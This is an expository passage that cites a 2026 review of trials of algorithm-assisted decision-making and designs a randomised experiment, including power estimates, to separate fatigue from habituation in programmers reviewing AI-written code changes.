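Few trials of AI advice are designed to detect changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm. They define a habituation effect that would help to separate fatigue from growing used to a machine:

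Habituation effect at decision t = average outcome with assistance on every decision up to t − average outcome with assistance for the first time at t

Everyone in this comparison has already made the same number of decisions, so if people who have had assistance all along do worse, that number alone cannot explain the difference.

An experiment on code review could use the same idea:

1. Professional programmers each review 200 code changes in a day. Independent experts have confirmed that ten are faulty and 190 are sound.
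2. Software shuffles the changes separately for each programmer, with five faulty ones in each half. Every fault then appears early for some people and late for others.
3. The researchers assign programmers at random to three groups. One reviews AI-written changes all day without a break. Another does the same but rests for 30 minutes after the 100th change. The third has no break and reviews human-written changes of similar difficulty before switching to AI-written ones at the 101st.
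4. The AI's quality stays constant. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, a sudden drop in quality caused a sharp loss of performance followed by a partial recovery, which a researcher could mistake for an effect of time.
5. Nobody learns their results until the end, because feedback may have caused the improvement that Dissanayake and colleagues saw.
6. The main outcomes are the share of faulty changes approved and the share of sound ones rejected, from which the researchers calculate d′ and the criterion. They register the analysis in advance.

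With 40 programmers in each group, there would be 200 decisions about faulty changes in each half of the day. That would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80%. The researchers would probably need more people, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. A more realistic fault rate of 2% would raise the minimum to 100 programmers per group.

If d′ fell over the day and the group that rested did better afterwards, that would be good evidence that fatigue makes reviewers less accurate and that breaks help. If the group that switched to AI-written changes caught more faults in the second half than the group that had reviewed them all day, habituation would be part of the problem, and rotating people between tasks might help more than rest. A change in the criterion alone would be harder to interpret, since a long run of sound changes could also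 make people more willing to approve. The researchers could test for that by repeating the experiment with more faulty changes.
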